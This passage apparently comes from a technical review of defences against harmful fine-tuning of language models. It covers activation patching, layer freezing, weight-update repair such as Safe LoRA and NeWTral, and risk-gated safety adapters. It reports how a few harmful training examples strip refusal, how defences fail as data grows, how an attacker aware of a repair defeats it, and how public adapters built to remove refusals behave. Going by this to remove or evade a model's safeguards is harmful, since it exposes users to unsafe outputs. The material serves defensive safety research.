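Probes only read a model's hidden states. Activation patching replaces them, which makes it possible to test whether they affect the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual form, in which researchers save activations from one run of a model and insert them into a run on a different prompt. Lee and colleagues kept the prompt the same and used two models:

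1. Run the original model on a harmful prompt and save its hidden state after one chosen layer.
2. Run the stripped model on the same prompt, and replace its hidden state after that layer with the saved one.
3. Let the stripped model's remaining layers finish the calculation and pick the next token.
4. Give that token to both models and repeat the replacement until the answer is complete.
5. Do this for many prompts, count the refusals, and start again with another layer.

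Replacing the state after the last layer gives the highest refusal rate that patching can be expected to reach. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest measured layer where patching restores at least half of that rate.

In stripped Llama-3.1-8B, patching after layer 12 gave a refusal rate of at most 0.05. Patching after layer 15 gave a rate between 0.77 and 0.91, and patching after layer 18 or any later layer gave at least 0.90. The transition depth was therefore 15, but only every third layer in this range was patched, so the change could have come anywhere from layer 13 to layer 15.

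Lee and colleagues tested whether inserting any foreign state could confuse the model into refusing. When they inserted states that the original model had produced for harmless prompts, refusal never rose above 0.10. States from a different harmful prompt restored roughly half of the original refusal in the middle layers. The effect therefore depends on what the inserted state contains, and it is strongest when the state comes from the same request.

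Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that patching results can change with the measure and method. The result here was fairly stable. When Lee and colleagues repeated the Llama analysis with cut-offs of a quarter and three quarters, the transition depth without freezing stayed at 15 in all three training runs.

The experiment shows that layers 16 to 31 of the stripped model can still produce a refusal if they receive the right input, even though training has changed them too. This is better evidence than the probe that harmful training leaves some of the refusal mechanism usable. It does not show that layer 15 produces refusal, because a state saved after layer 15 carries the combined result of every layer up to that point. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this general feature of patching.

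It also suggests that a provider could protect refusal by freezing every layer up to the transition depth. The upper layers would then always receive the original hidden state, which appears to be all they need to refuse.

### Freezing the layers and repeating the attack

Lee and colleagues froze those layers in all six models and repeated the training on 100 harmful examples, changing only the layers above. In Llama-3.1-8B, they froze the first 18 of 32 layers (0 to 17). The model originally refused 92% to 96% of the test prompts. After the restricted training it refused 0% to 1%, the same as without freezing. The table gives ranges over three training runs per model.

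| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before | Refusal after, with freezing | Transition depth without freezing | Transition depth with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.01 | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 19 | 22–23 |
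| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 36–40 | 43 |

Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of each model worked no better, leaving refusal at 0.07 or less. On all six models, freezing the chosen layers reduced the number of answers that a harmful-content classifier rated unsafe, but it did not preserve refusal.

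The result does not depend on adapters. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's weights directly, with layers 0 to 17 frozen, refusal again fell to between 0.00 and 0.01. They also froze the layer bands that Li, Yao and colleagues published for four models, each in its own model. Refusal fell from above 0.92 to between 0.00 and 0.19, and freezing the published band did not preserve refusal clearly better than freezing an equally wide band elsewhere in any of the four.

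Lee and colleagues say that the original tests of these bands used ordinary instruction data or backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). Baek's slides also list a test with harmful data, so the original defence may have worked in some harmful-data setting, but it did not work in this one.

### Why protecting the location was not enough

Refusal depends on at least two steps. The lower layers have to produce a suitable hidden state, and the upper layers have to turn it into a refusal. The unrestricted training damaged the hidden state but left the upper layers able to refuse, so restoring the state restored refusal. When Lee and colleagues froze the lower layers, training changed the upper layers until they no longer refused even with the original state as input.

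The transition depth shows where one particular round of training damaged refusal. Freezing layers changes the training, so that depth cannot show where damage could occur with those layers frozen.

In Llama, the transition stayed at layer 15 when Lee and colleagues froze only layers 0 to 5, but moved to layers 27 and 28 when they froze layers 0 to 17. They also tried the reverse experiment, inserting hidden states from the restricted stripped model into the original one. At layer 28, this cut the original model's refusal from at least 0.93 to 0.00, while states from a harmless fine-tune left it at 0.78 to 0.85.

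The evidence for relocation is weaker in the other five models. Some movement was inevitable because the frozen layers are identical in the original and stripped models, so patching there can't change anything and the transition could only appear above them. In OLMo-2-7B it appeared at layer 18, the same layer as in one of the unrestricted runs. The failure to preserve refusal is well supported on all six models, but only Llama shows a large shift in where the damage occurs.

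Freezing far more of the model helped in some cases. When only the last one or two layers could be trained, the two OLMo models kept refusal rates of 0.33 to 0.96, but the other four fell to 0.13 or lower. Freezing a middle band also leaves the layers on both sides open to training. When Lee and colleagues trained only the first four layers, refusal fell to 0.32 or lower on every model.

Earlier work on factual knowledge also found a gap between locating something in a model and controlling it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a form of patching to find where the language model GPT-J stored 652 facts, then edited the model to replace those facts with false ones. Some layers were easier to edit than others, regardless of where the fact seemed to be stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding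 the patching result raised this to only 94.8%.

Wei and colleagues had also tried freezing the weights most important for safety in Llama-2-7B-chat while fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. After training on 100 examples, the attack success rate was 0.94 with no weights frozen and 0.89 with about two thirds of the weights frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning may create alternative routes around the existing safety mechanism. Li, Su and colleagues propose that other neurons may take over the function of frozen ones. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* that safety and general ability cannot be cleanly separated, which is another possible explanation.

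If refusal is fragile because it depends on a small part of the model, developers could try spreading it out. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually switch off the neurons that matter most for safety while training the model to keep refusing without them. This made four models much more resistant to attacks that disable neurons or cancel the refusal direction. The paper doesn't cover harmful fine-tuning, so its results don't show whether spreading refusal out would have helped in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

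Adding the original refusal direction back did not fully repair the damaged models either. When Lee and colleagues tried this on stripped Llama-3.1-8B, refusal recovered to 0.37 at best. On Qwen2.5-14B, one version of this repair reached 0.98, but the model then also refused 0.66 of harmless prompts. A damaged model may have lost more than the direction that controls refusal in an intact one.

### Where freezing does help

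Freezing worked much better when the training data contained only a few harmful examples. Without any protection, five harmful examples cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmful prompts to 5% or less. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the model still refused 91% to 96% of them. Freezing the last 18 layers instead kept the rate at only 16% to 24%, so the position of the frozen layers mattered here. Freezing the early layers still preserved refusal with ten harmful examples, but it had stopped working by twenty-five.

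Freezing the lower layers preserved refusal to different degrees in the other models. After fine-tuning on 25 harmful examples, the refusal rate was 0.95 to 0.98 in OLMo-2-7B, but only 0.21 to 0.52 in Tulu-3-8B and 0.33 to 0.60 in Qwen2.5-14B.

In a more realistic case, a customer's training data is mostly useful but accidentally includes some harmful material. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 100 examples, varying the share that was harmful.

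| Harmful share | Refusal without freezing | Refusal with layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00–0.10 | 0.74–0.92 |
| 15% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.14 |
| 35% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.04 |

At 5%, the model also learned most of what it was supposed to. Its loss on held-out answers fell from 1.942 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 without freezing. This is useful for a company that fine-tunes models for customers and wants some protection against contaminated data.

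Treating 5% as a safe level would be risky, though, because the number of harmful examples may matter more than their share. In a set of 100 examples, 5% is only five harmful ones, and freezing also worked when the model trained on only five harmful examples. A set of 10,000 examples with the same share would contain 500 harmful ones, and Lee and colleagues never tested more than 100.

Small tests can make other defences look more robust than they are. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which tries to preserve the internal features behind refusal during fine-tuning, uses only ten harmful examples in its main test. The frozen Llama model also passed with ten. A defence needs testing with several larger sets of harmful examples to show how far its protection extends.

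Freezing layers also works only if whoever fine-tunes the model keeps them frozen. For open-weight models, freezing is therefore mainly a precaution for people who want the model to keep refusing, as is a restoring module.

### Removing the largest parts of the update

Freezing has to happen during training, so it can't help with a model that someone has already altered. Other defences target specific locations after training. *SLDR* (2026) repairs a small set of layers that seem to affect refusal most. Lee and colleagues looked for the damage in the weight update itself.

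An adapter of rank 16 makes a change ΔW to a weight matrix. A standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits that change into 16 simpler parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₁₆u₁₆v₁₆ᵀ

Each v is a direction in the matrix's input, the matching u is a direction in its output, and σ is the strength of the connection between them. Lee and colleagues removed the two parts with the largest σ from every adapted matrix. Their method requires the original and altered weights, but not the data that caused the damage.

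On four models, the repair returned refusal to between 0.76 and 1.00. Removing two random parts never raised it above 0.26, but random parts are usually smaller than the top two, so the comparison doesn't prove that the strongest parts are specifically about refusal. Averaged over 12 runs on three of the models, the repair also raised refusal on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, from 0.003 to 0.813, and over-refusal stayed below 1%. The original models scored 0.882 on HarmBench.

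It is harder to judge how much useful training is lost. Lee and colleagues took nine Llama adapters trained on mixed data and removed the fewest parts needed to restore refusal. On average, the models kept 98% of their improvement in predicting the reference answers, but only 28% of their improvement in matching the wording of those answers when writing their own. A customer who cares about the form of the answers might lose much of the benefit of fine-tuning.

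Ordinary changes to the training also weakened the repair on Llama-3.1-8B. In one series of runs, refusal after the repair fell from 0.85 with the shortest training to 0.34 with the longest. The two strongest parts of the update made up 50% to 61% of its squared size throughout the series, but the update as a whole grew. What was left after the repair was therefore larger too, by a factor of about three according to a rough calculation from the averages.

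An attacker who knew about the repair and adapted to it reduced refusal after the repair to 0.00 on the same model. Lee and colleagues recommend five checks for work of this kind, one of which is telling the attacker about the defence.

They also tried to predict when the repair would fail, using only the update. They calibrated a detector on 75 harmless Llama adapters and set it to raise few false alarms. It caught only 3 of 14 failures, and 10 of the 11 it missed came from ordinary training with no attempt to evade the repair.

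## Repairing downloaded adapters before they are loaded

People who download an adapter rarely get its training data. If the adapter leaves a model answering harmful requests, retraining it on refusals alone could weaken the skill it was downloaded for. Another option is to edit the adapter's weights before loading it, as Lee and colleagues did by removing the strongest parts of an update. Most of these methods first estimate which directions in the weights are associated with safe behaviour, then alter the adapter to fit that estimate.

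### One safety subspace for every adapter

Many developers publish a pretrained model alongside its instruction-tuned version. For each weight matrix that an adapter changes, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract the pretrained weights from the instruction-tuned ones:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

They assume that V defines a safety subspace, meaning a set of directions in the weights that go with safe behaviour. They then project the adapter's update ΔW (its scaled product BA) onto that subspace:

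P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

ΔW_repaired = PΔW

Projection keeps the part of the update that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. If the subspace were the single direction (1, 0), an update of (3, 4) would become (3, 0). Safe LoRA replaces the update with its projection only in layers where the cosine between the two is below a threshold. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the example it is 0.6, so Safe LoRA would replace the update at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5.

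If V is square and invertible, the exact formula makes P the identity matrix, so the projection changes nothing. For their main results, Hsu and colleagues used a faster approximation, VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. This scales each direction according to how strongly V acts on it, so it best preserves the directions that instruction tuning changed most.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an adapter trained on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 3.03% to 95.76%, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 3.03%. The repaired model scored 6.34 out of 10 for general answer quality, compared with 6.31 for the original. The close match suggests that the projection removed most of what the adapter did, which does no harm when the adapter has learned nothing useful. A more demanding test mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries. Safe LoRA cut the attack success rate from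 45.45% to 8.79%, while the summarisation score fell only from 50.66 to 49.79, compared with 34 without an adapter.

*Safe Pruning LoRA*, or SPLoRA (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), is one of two later methods that use the same difference between aligned and unaligned weights. It deletes the adapter from the layers where the adapter's update lies furthest from its projection. In a similar summarisation test on Gemma-7B-it, SPLoRA cut the attack success rate from 70.46% to 25.64%, compared with 33.56% for Safe LoRA.

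Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, shrink the suspect parts of an update instead of cutting them out. They estimate safety directions for both the input and the output of each matrix. The part of the update that fits both stays as it is, and the method multiplies each remaining part by

1/(1 + λ), where λ = size of that part / reference size

Both sizes are squared, and the reference depends mainly on the part left unchanged. A part equal to the reference is halved, and one three times as large keeps a quarter of its strength. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, CSULoRA cut the attack success rate from 60.58% to 1.73%. A projection can evidently work on one model and fail on another, since Safe LoRA left the rate at 62.12% in the same test but cut it from 48.85% to 4.04% on Gemma-3-4B-it.

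SaLoRA works during training, so it can't repair a finished adapter. To build it, Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, ran about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model and found the main directions U in each layer's output. They then multiplied the adapter's output by a fixed matrix:

C = I − UUᵀ

SaLoRA removes anything the adapter would add within a subspace that is meant to stay unchanged, whereas Safe LoRA projects the update into a safety subspace. After ordinary instruction training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate of harmful answers was 3.5% with SaLoRA, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 23.7% with a plain adapter.

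These results don't give a reliable ranking. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original tests of SaLoRA and Safe LoRA used different layers, training settings, harmful questions and judges.

A more basic doubt about V is that it contains everything the model learned from instruction tuning, not just refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on either maths problems or harmful examples, then kept only the part of each update that lay along V's strongest directions. This preserved more of the maths skill than keeping the same amount of the update in random directions, but it also preserved more of the harmful behaviour. V's strongest directions seem to be ones where any change has a large effect, so projecting onto them does not reliably filter out harm.

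### Whether different adapters need the same correction

In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) tested a related assumption, that one correction can make every adapter safe. Their repair method, Neural Weight Translation (NeWTral), learns from pairs of adapters. They trained ten adapters for each of eight fields, including medicine, law, finance and chemistry, each on a different dataset. For each adapter, they also trained a safe version on the same data with safety examples mixed in.

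The seven pretrained models that received the adapters had no trained refusal, so any refusal should come from the adapter. The average attack success rate was 69.8% with the ordinary adapters and 1.4% with the safe versions. The gap shows how much refusal the safety examples added, since the models had none for the ordinary adapters to destroy.

The correction for a field is the difference between the two updates:

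correction = safe update − ordinary update

Arazzi and colleagues compared these corrections across the eight fields on Qwen2.5-7B, one weight matrix at a time. The mean cosine similarity over 5,488 comparisons was 0.028, and all values fell between -0.30 and 0.30. The mean cosine similarity between an adapter's update and that of its safe version was 0.207. They conclude that making a medical adapter safe takes a different change from making a legal one safe, and that no fixed direction can serve both.

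This is good evidence that no single fixed change reproduces the whole correction for every field. It is weaker evidence against a shared subspace, because perpendicular corrections can still lie in the same subspace. Safe LoRA's V covers many directions, so a low cosine between corrections doesn't rule out a shared subspace.

Arazzi and colleagues accept that an operator spanning several fields' directions might work, but they expect it to need more directions for each field it covers. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It analysed 500 Mistral-7B adapters trained on different tasks and found most of the information in 16 or fewer directions per layer. However, those were ordinary task adapters, and safety corrections may not fit into so few directions.

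A small part shared by all the corrections could also matter, even if the cosine between them is low. Suppose each correction is the sum of the same vector of length 1 and its own vector of length 6, with all these vectors at right angles to each other. The cosine between any two corrections is then 1/(1 + 36), or about 0.027, but adding the shared vector alone might still be enough to make every adapted model refuse.

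Some of the unrelated part may be ordinary variation between training runs. An adapter and its safe version learned from the same field's data, yet their updates have a cosine of 0.207, so they point in mostly different directions. The 0.207 is not quite comparable with the 0.028, because it was measured between whole updates, while the 0.028 was measured between differences in updates. Comparing the corrections for two adapters from the same field would be a fairer test.

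The corrections may look more alike in a model that already has refusal training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found that training on safety examples changes the weights of such models mostly along a few directions. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 95.5%, which further training on a single refusal example reduced to 0.0%. The same repair reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 98.8% to 10.0%. One example is unlikely to teach refusal from scratch, so these models probably still had much of what they needed to refuse harmful requests. The pretrained models in the NeWTral tests had no earlier refusal training to recover.

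Corrections that change the weights in very different ways could also have a similar effect on refusal inside the model, one that is hard to see in the weights. Arazzi and colleagues measured hidden states along a single refusal direction, calculated much as Arditi and colleagues did. Repairing an adapter raised this measurement by 36.7 on harmful prompts but only 6.1 on harmless ones. Mou and colleagues similarly found that safety training with an adapter could change the weights a lot while barely shifting the hidden states for harmless prompts.

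### How NeWTral translates an adapter

NeWTral replaces the fixed projection with neural networks that compute a separate correction for each adapter. It treats the adapter's matrices A and B separately:

1. Write the numbers in one matrix out as a long list.
2. Pass the list through a network trained on matrices of the same shape.
3. Arrange the output as a matrix again and put it in place of the original.
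4. Repeat for every matrix, then load the repaired adapter as usual.

The networks learn to predict the safe version's weights, W_s, from the ordinary adapter's weights, W_u. Eight adapters per field supply the training pairs, and the other two are for testing. This stage uses no text because W_s already reflects the safety examples.

Arazzi and colleagues use two translators, an aggressive one and a cautious one. The aggressive translator is a plain network T that tries to produce the safe weights in a single step, with the loss

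loss = ‖T(W_u) − W_s‖²

The cautious translator uses a technique called flow matching. During training, it gets points along the straight line from the ordinary weights to the safe ones:

x(t) = (1 − t)W_u + tW_s, with t running from 0 to 1

At each point, it learns to predict the direction of travel, W_s − W_u. To repair a new adapter, it starts from that adapter's weights and takes many small steps in the directions it predicts.

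On average, the cautious translator moved an adapter about 0.23 times the distance to its safe version, and the aggressive one moved it 1.19 times that distance. The aggressive translator also made adapters for different fields very similar to each other. The mean cosine similarity between their updates was 0.909 after aggressive translation, compared with 0.083 after cautious translation and 0.085 for the real safe versions.

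The aggressive translator unintentionally tested the effect of giving every adapter much the same replacement. This produced refusals, with an average attack success rate of about 13%, but it failed as a repair because accuracy on questions from the adapters' own fields fell by 23.0 percentage points.

A third network, the router, blends the two results. For each matrix it computes a number g between 0 and 1 from six simple features, such as the average weight, the largest weight and the layer's position. The repaired matrix is

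W_repaired = (1 − g) × cautious result + g × aggressive result

The router's training loss adds two squared distances, one from the repaired matrix to the cautious result and one from the repaired matrix to the safe version. If S is the cautious result and D is the aggressive result minus S, the best value is

g = ⟨W_s − S, D⟩ / (2‖D‖²)

The numerator measures how much of the remaining correction lies in the aggressive translator's direction. The 2 appears because g is also pulled toward the cautious result, so the best g would be only 0.5 even if the aggressive result matched the safe version exactly. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average g ranged from 0.18 to 0.30 across matrix types.

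The router doesn't have W_s when it repairs a new adapter, so it estimates g from the six features. Across 1,568 matrices from four fields, its estimates had a correlation of 0.846 with the size of the correction each matrix needed. Their correlation with layer position was only −0.094, so the router was doing more than applying stronger corrections to later layers.

Someone repairing an adapter needs only its weights and a translator trained for the adapter's base model. The repair requires no further training or examples, and the repaired adapter runs as fast as the original. Whoever publishes the translator does need data, and must train many pairs of adapters for each base model. A translator for one model won't work on another, because Arazzi and colleagues fit its networks to that model's adapters and matrix shapes.

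### Results on new adapters from familiar fields

Arazzi and colleagues tested the repairs on adapters that the translators had not been trained on. They scored the answers to harmful prompts with two classifiers and a search for refusal phrases. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, averaged over these three methods.

| Pretrained model | Ordinary adapter | Cautious only | Aggressive only | Router | Safe version |
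|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6 | 21.6 | 22.2 | 7.4 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.4 | 35.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 32.5 | 9.9 | 16.6 | 7.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.3 | 14.2 | 22.0 | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 68.9 | 16.2 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.3 | 45.0 | 5.3 | 20.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.6 | 43.7 | 6.3 | 22.9 | 1.4 |
| Average | 69.8 | 29.9 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 1.4 |

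With the router, the average fell from about 70% to 13%. This was no better than the aggressive translator alone, but the router kept far more of each adapter's knowledge. The remaining harmful answers were most common on the two largest models, where the cautious translator was weakest.

Arazzi and colleagues report that about 88% of the knowledge survived. That figure is based on two measures of similarity in meaning. It shows how closely the repaired adapter's answers to harmless questions resembled the original adapter's, not how many facts survived. The score can also stay fairly high when accuracy drops sharply, since the aggressive translator still scored 67% after losing 23.0 points of accuracy. Accuracy is a better guide. It fell by 3.7 points on average with the router and by 2.8 points in the safe versions, so the router reduced accuracy only slightly more than training with safety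 data did. But the accuracy test had only 160 questions, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

The repaired models sometimes avoided harm without refusing. After cautious translation, only 13% of answers to harmful legal prompts were refusals, and many of the others were stock legal text that didn't address the request. Chemistry was harder because the specialist knowledge was often what a harmful request needed. After cautious translation, the models refused 40% of the harmful chemistry prompts, and the router raised this to 77%.

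The repair gave less protection against jailbreak prompts. On prompts generated by two automated methods, one of the classifiers judged 27.9% and 32.7% of the repaired models' answers harmful, down from 71.8% and 88.9% before the repair.

To see whether the translator could handle an unfamiliar field, Arazzi and colleagues left one field's adapters (academic, biomedical or chemistry) out of its training, then tested it on that field, for each of four base models. Averaged over the three fields, the attack success rate measured by one classifier was 0.7 to 6.7 points higher than when training had included the field. The rate measured by the other classifier ranged from 2.5 points lower to 6.9 points higher, and the similarity of harmless answers changed by at most 2.1 points. The increases in attack success are small relative to the starting rate of around 70%, which suggests that the translator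 learned something that carries over between fields, even though the corrections have little in common when compared as whole vectors.

### The comparison with projection methods

Arazzi and colleagues also compared NeWTral with the earlier methods, averaging the results over the eight fields. Safe LoRA and NeWTral repaired adapters on a pretrained model, while the other three methods used an instruction-tuned model because their designs require one.

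| Method | Base model | Attack success rate before → after | Share of successes removed | Similarity of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with safety data | Pretrained | 71.39% → 2.00% | 97.2% | 88.22% |
| NeWTral with router | Pretrained | 71.39% → 10.46% | 85.4% | 87.35% |
| Safe LoRA | Pretrained | 71.39% → 53.71% | 24.8% | 65.59% |
| CSULoRA | Instruction-tuned | 54.14% → 43.63% | 19.4% | 68.02% |
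| SPLoRA | Instruction-tuned | 54.14% → 46.78% | 13.6% | 73.18% |
| SaLoRA | Instruction-tuned | 54.14% → 54.48% | −0.6% | 64.95% |

Comparing the share removed accounts for the different starting rates, and NeWTral still does far better than the projection methods. But the tasks aren't equivalent. On an instruction-tuned model, a method can succeed by shrinking the adapter until the model's own refusals return, whereas a pretrained model never learned to refuse, so shrinking its adapter can't restore refusals. Safe LoRA had this disadvantage, although Arazzi and colleagues gave it the safe version of each adapter as a reference.

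The results for CSULoRA are especially hard to reconcile with those of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, who got rates below 2% on two models. They trained their adapters on data that was 5% harmful and tested them on a general set of harmful requests, whereas Arazzi and colleagues used ordinary professional data and many specialist questions. The instruction-tuned model may have answered many of those questions without an adapter, in which case restoring its original behaviour could not bring the rate close to zero. The comparison doesn't include that model on its own, so we can't tell how much refusal there was to restore.

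NeWTral also had the advantage that the test adapters came from the same eight fields, training recipe and safety data as the pairs it was trained on. Its lead is convincing for adapters of that kind, but the comparison is weaker evidence of how it would perform on whatever adapter a user downloads.

### Fourteen public adapters

Arazzi and colleagues therefore downloaded 14 adapters from the Hugging Face Hub, a public site for sharing models. Some had unrelated purposes such as correcting scanned text, some covered the same fields as the training pairs, and some were deliberately unsafe. They tested the adapters with 1,000 misuse prompts in total. After repair, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, and 12 of the 14 adapters improved.

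Requiring coherence matters because nonsense from a damaged model can distort a safety score by counting as either safe or unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a widely used classifier labelled as unsafe many one-character answers from a model trained on multiple-choice questions. Broken output doesn't explain the improvement in the NeWTral test, because the share of empty, nearly empty or nonsensical answers stayed almost level, at 2.7% before the repair and 2.8% after, and the average answer went from 43 words to 41.

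However, harmful answers fell by only about 29% in relative terms, compared with about 81% in the earlier tests, which used adapters that Arazzi and colleagues had trained themselves. For an adapter that gave risky financial advice, the harmful share dropped from 63% to 16%, but two other adapters got worse by 4 and 6 points. Much of each of those two had passed through without translation.

An adapter's rank can prevent the translator from repairing it. Arazzi and colleagues trained the translator on rank-32 adapters, and its networks accept only matrices of matching shapes. They converted a rank-64 adapter to rank 32 by keeping the strongest parts of its update, and the repair then cut its share of harmful responses from 78% to 58%. This shows the conversion can work, but they tested it on only one adapter.

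The repair could also make individual answers worse. According to the harmfulness classifier, which can count an incoherent answer as harmful, 207 of the 1,000 answers changed from harmful to safe and 61 from safe to harmful. The overall harmful rate fell from 51.4% to 36.8%. A business that repaired an adapter this way would still need to test it on the requests it cares about most.

Five of the 14 adapters were made specifically to remove refusals from instruction-tuned models, but Arazzi and colleagues loaded them onto pretrained models, which had no trained refusals to remove. With one of these adapters, the share of harmful answers fell from 80% to 42% after the repair. This is evidence that the translator can add some refusal to an unfamiliar adapter. The study did not test whether it can stop the same adapter from removing an instruction-tuned model's refusals.

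The same limit applies to all the NeWTral results, which measure how much safety a repaired adapter can give a model that doesn't refuse on its own, not whether a model's existing refusals survive when someone loads an adapter. Most businesses run instruction-tuned models, and each of those would need a translator trained on pairs of adapters made for it. The method also assumes that the adapter's publisher is careless or doesn't know about the repair, because a publisher who knows the translator can make an adapter that stays harmful after translation.

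## Safety modules that act only on risky prompts

A repaired adapter, like a fixed safety adapter, affects every answer a model gives, even to harmless questions. Two designs from July and August 2026 check each prompt first and act only if it looks harmful. One sets the strength of a safety adapter based on the check, and the other chooses between the model's normal answer and a refusal. Both leave the main weights unchanged.

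### Scaling a safety adapter by risk

*CLEAR* (2026) adds a gate to a safety adapter. The gate is a small neural network that gives each prompt a score q between 0 and 1, based on the model's hidden states at three middle and later layers. In every weight matrix that the adapter covers, an input h then produces

h → Wh + qΔWh

W is the frozen matrix and ΔW is the adapter's correction. The model is exactly the original when q is 0, and the adapter works at full strength when q is 1. Suppose one number in the output is 2 without the adapter, and the full correction is −3. A harmless prompt with q = 0.02 gives 1.94, while a harmful prompt with q = 0.95 gives −0.85. An uncertain score of q = 0.5 gives an output of 0.5, which is still positive, so the model might still comply.

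The software runs each prompt through the model twice, first with the adapter off to compute q, then with the adapter at strength q. It keeps the same q for the whole answer, without rescoring as the model writes. Merging a gated adapter into the weights removes the gate, because it fixes q at one value for every prompt.

CLEAR's developers train the gate and the adapter together on about 262,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, roughly half of them harmful. The gate learns from labels and also from pairs of prompts:

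pair loss = max(0, m − (q_harmful − q_harmless))

This loss reaches zero only when the harmful prompt scores higher by at least the margin m. The adapter learns only from harmful prompts with safe answers. On Gemma-2-2B-it, a gate trained on labels alone resulted in an attack success rate of 3.25% instead of 0%.

The table compares CLEAR with the original models and with an always-on adapter of the same rank. XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous and unsafe prompts that resemble them. All figures are percentages, each the median of three runs.

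| Model | Version | HarmBench attack success | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | 32.3 | 88.5 | 2.8 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| | Always-on adapter | 0.0 | 82.5 | 6.4 | 66.7 | 64.2 |
| | CLEAR | 0.5 | 92.5 | 4.8 | 73.5 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Original | 9.5 | 48.5 | 4.8 | 46.5 | 56.7 |
| | Always-on adapter | 1.0 | 88.5 | 4.4 | 38.2 | 54.5 |
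| | CLEAR | 0.0 | 96.0 | 9.6 | 41.6 | 55.4 |

On Llama, both modules almost eliminated harmful answers. The rates move in steps of a quarter of a point, which is consistent with a test of 400 prompts. A rate of 0.5% is therefore about two harmful answers, and the always-on adapter's lead is too small to mean much. The gated version kept far more of the model's maths ability but scored slightly lower than the always-on adapter on MMLU. If q were 0 on every MMLU question, the score would match the original model's, so the 3.1-point fall from that score means the adapter was active on some ordinary exam questions.

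It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the gate. CLEAR's adapter was trained only on harmful prompts and the always-on adapter on the full training set, so the two differ in more than the gate. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, q averaged only 0.09 higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, yet attack success fell from 22.5% to 0.25% and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. The adapter may therefore do little harm to maths accuracy even when it is partly on, though maths questions may also get lower q scores than the safe prompts measured.

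*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to models that take images as well as text. It gives a cleaner comparison because it tests the same adapter with and without a gate. The gate checks the answer as the model writes it. If the estimated risk passes 0.8, the adapter switches on for the next eight tokens, and each new warning restarts the count.

On Qwen3.5-9B, the average safety score over five tests was 86.6 without the adapter, 88.9 with the gated adapter and 89.4 with the adapter always on. The average scores for general ability were 67.9, 67.6 and 60.4, respectively. In this case the gate clearly preserved general ability, and safety was only slightly lower than with the adapter always on. The safety gap was larger on MSSBench, which tests whether a model notices danger in an image's context. The gated adapter scored 56.9 there, and the always-on adapter scored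 66.1.

### Generating a side network for each copy

CLEAR's main tests use models that already refuse many harmful requests. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) starts with model copies whose refusals weakened during fine-tuning on harmless data. It adds a small separate network, called a side network, that uses the copy's hidden states to classify prompts as harmful or harmless.

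Hidden states differ between copies, so a side network trained for one copy might work badly on another. Training a new one every time would take data and compute. Aliev and colleagues instead use a hypernetwork, which is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The process has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the original model on several ordinary datasets to make a set of altered copies.
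2. Train a side network for each copy to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.
3. Train the hypernetwork to produce those side networks' weights from a "fingerprint" of each copy.
4. For a new copy, compute its fingerprint from 50 ordinary prompts in its field and generate a side network.
5. Score each incoming prompt, refuse if the score is above 0.5, and otherwise let the copy answer as usual.

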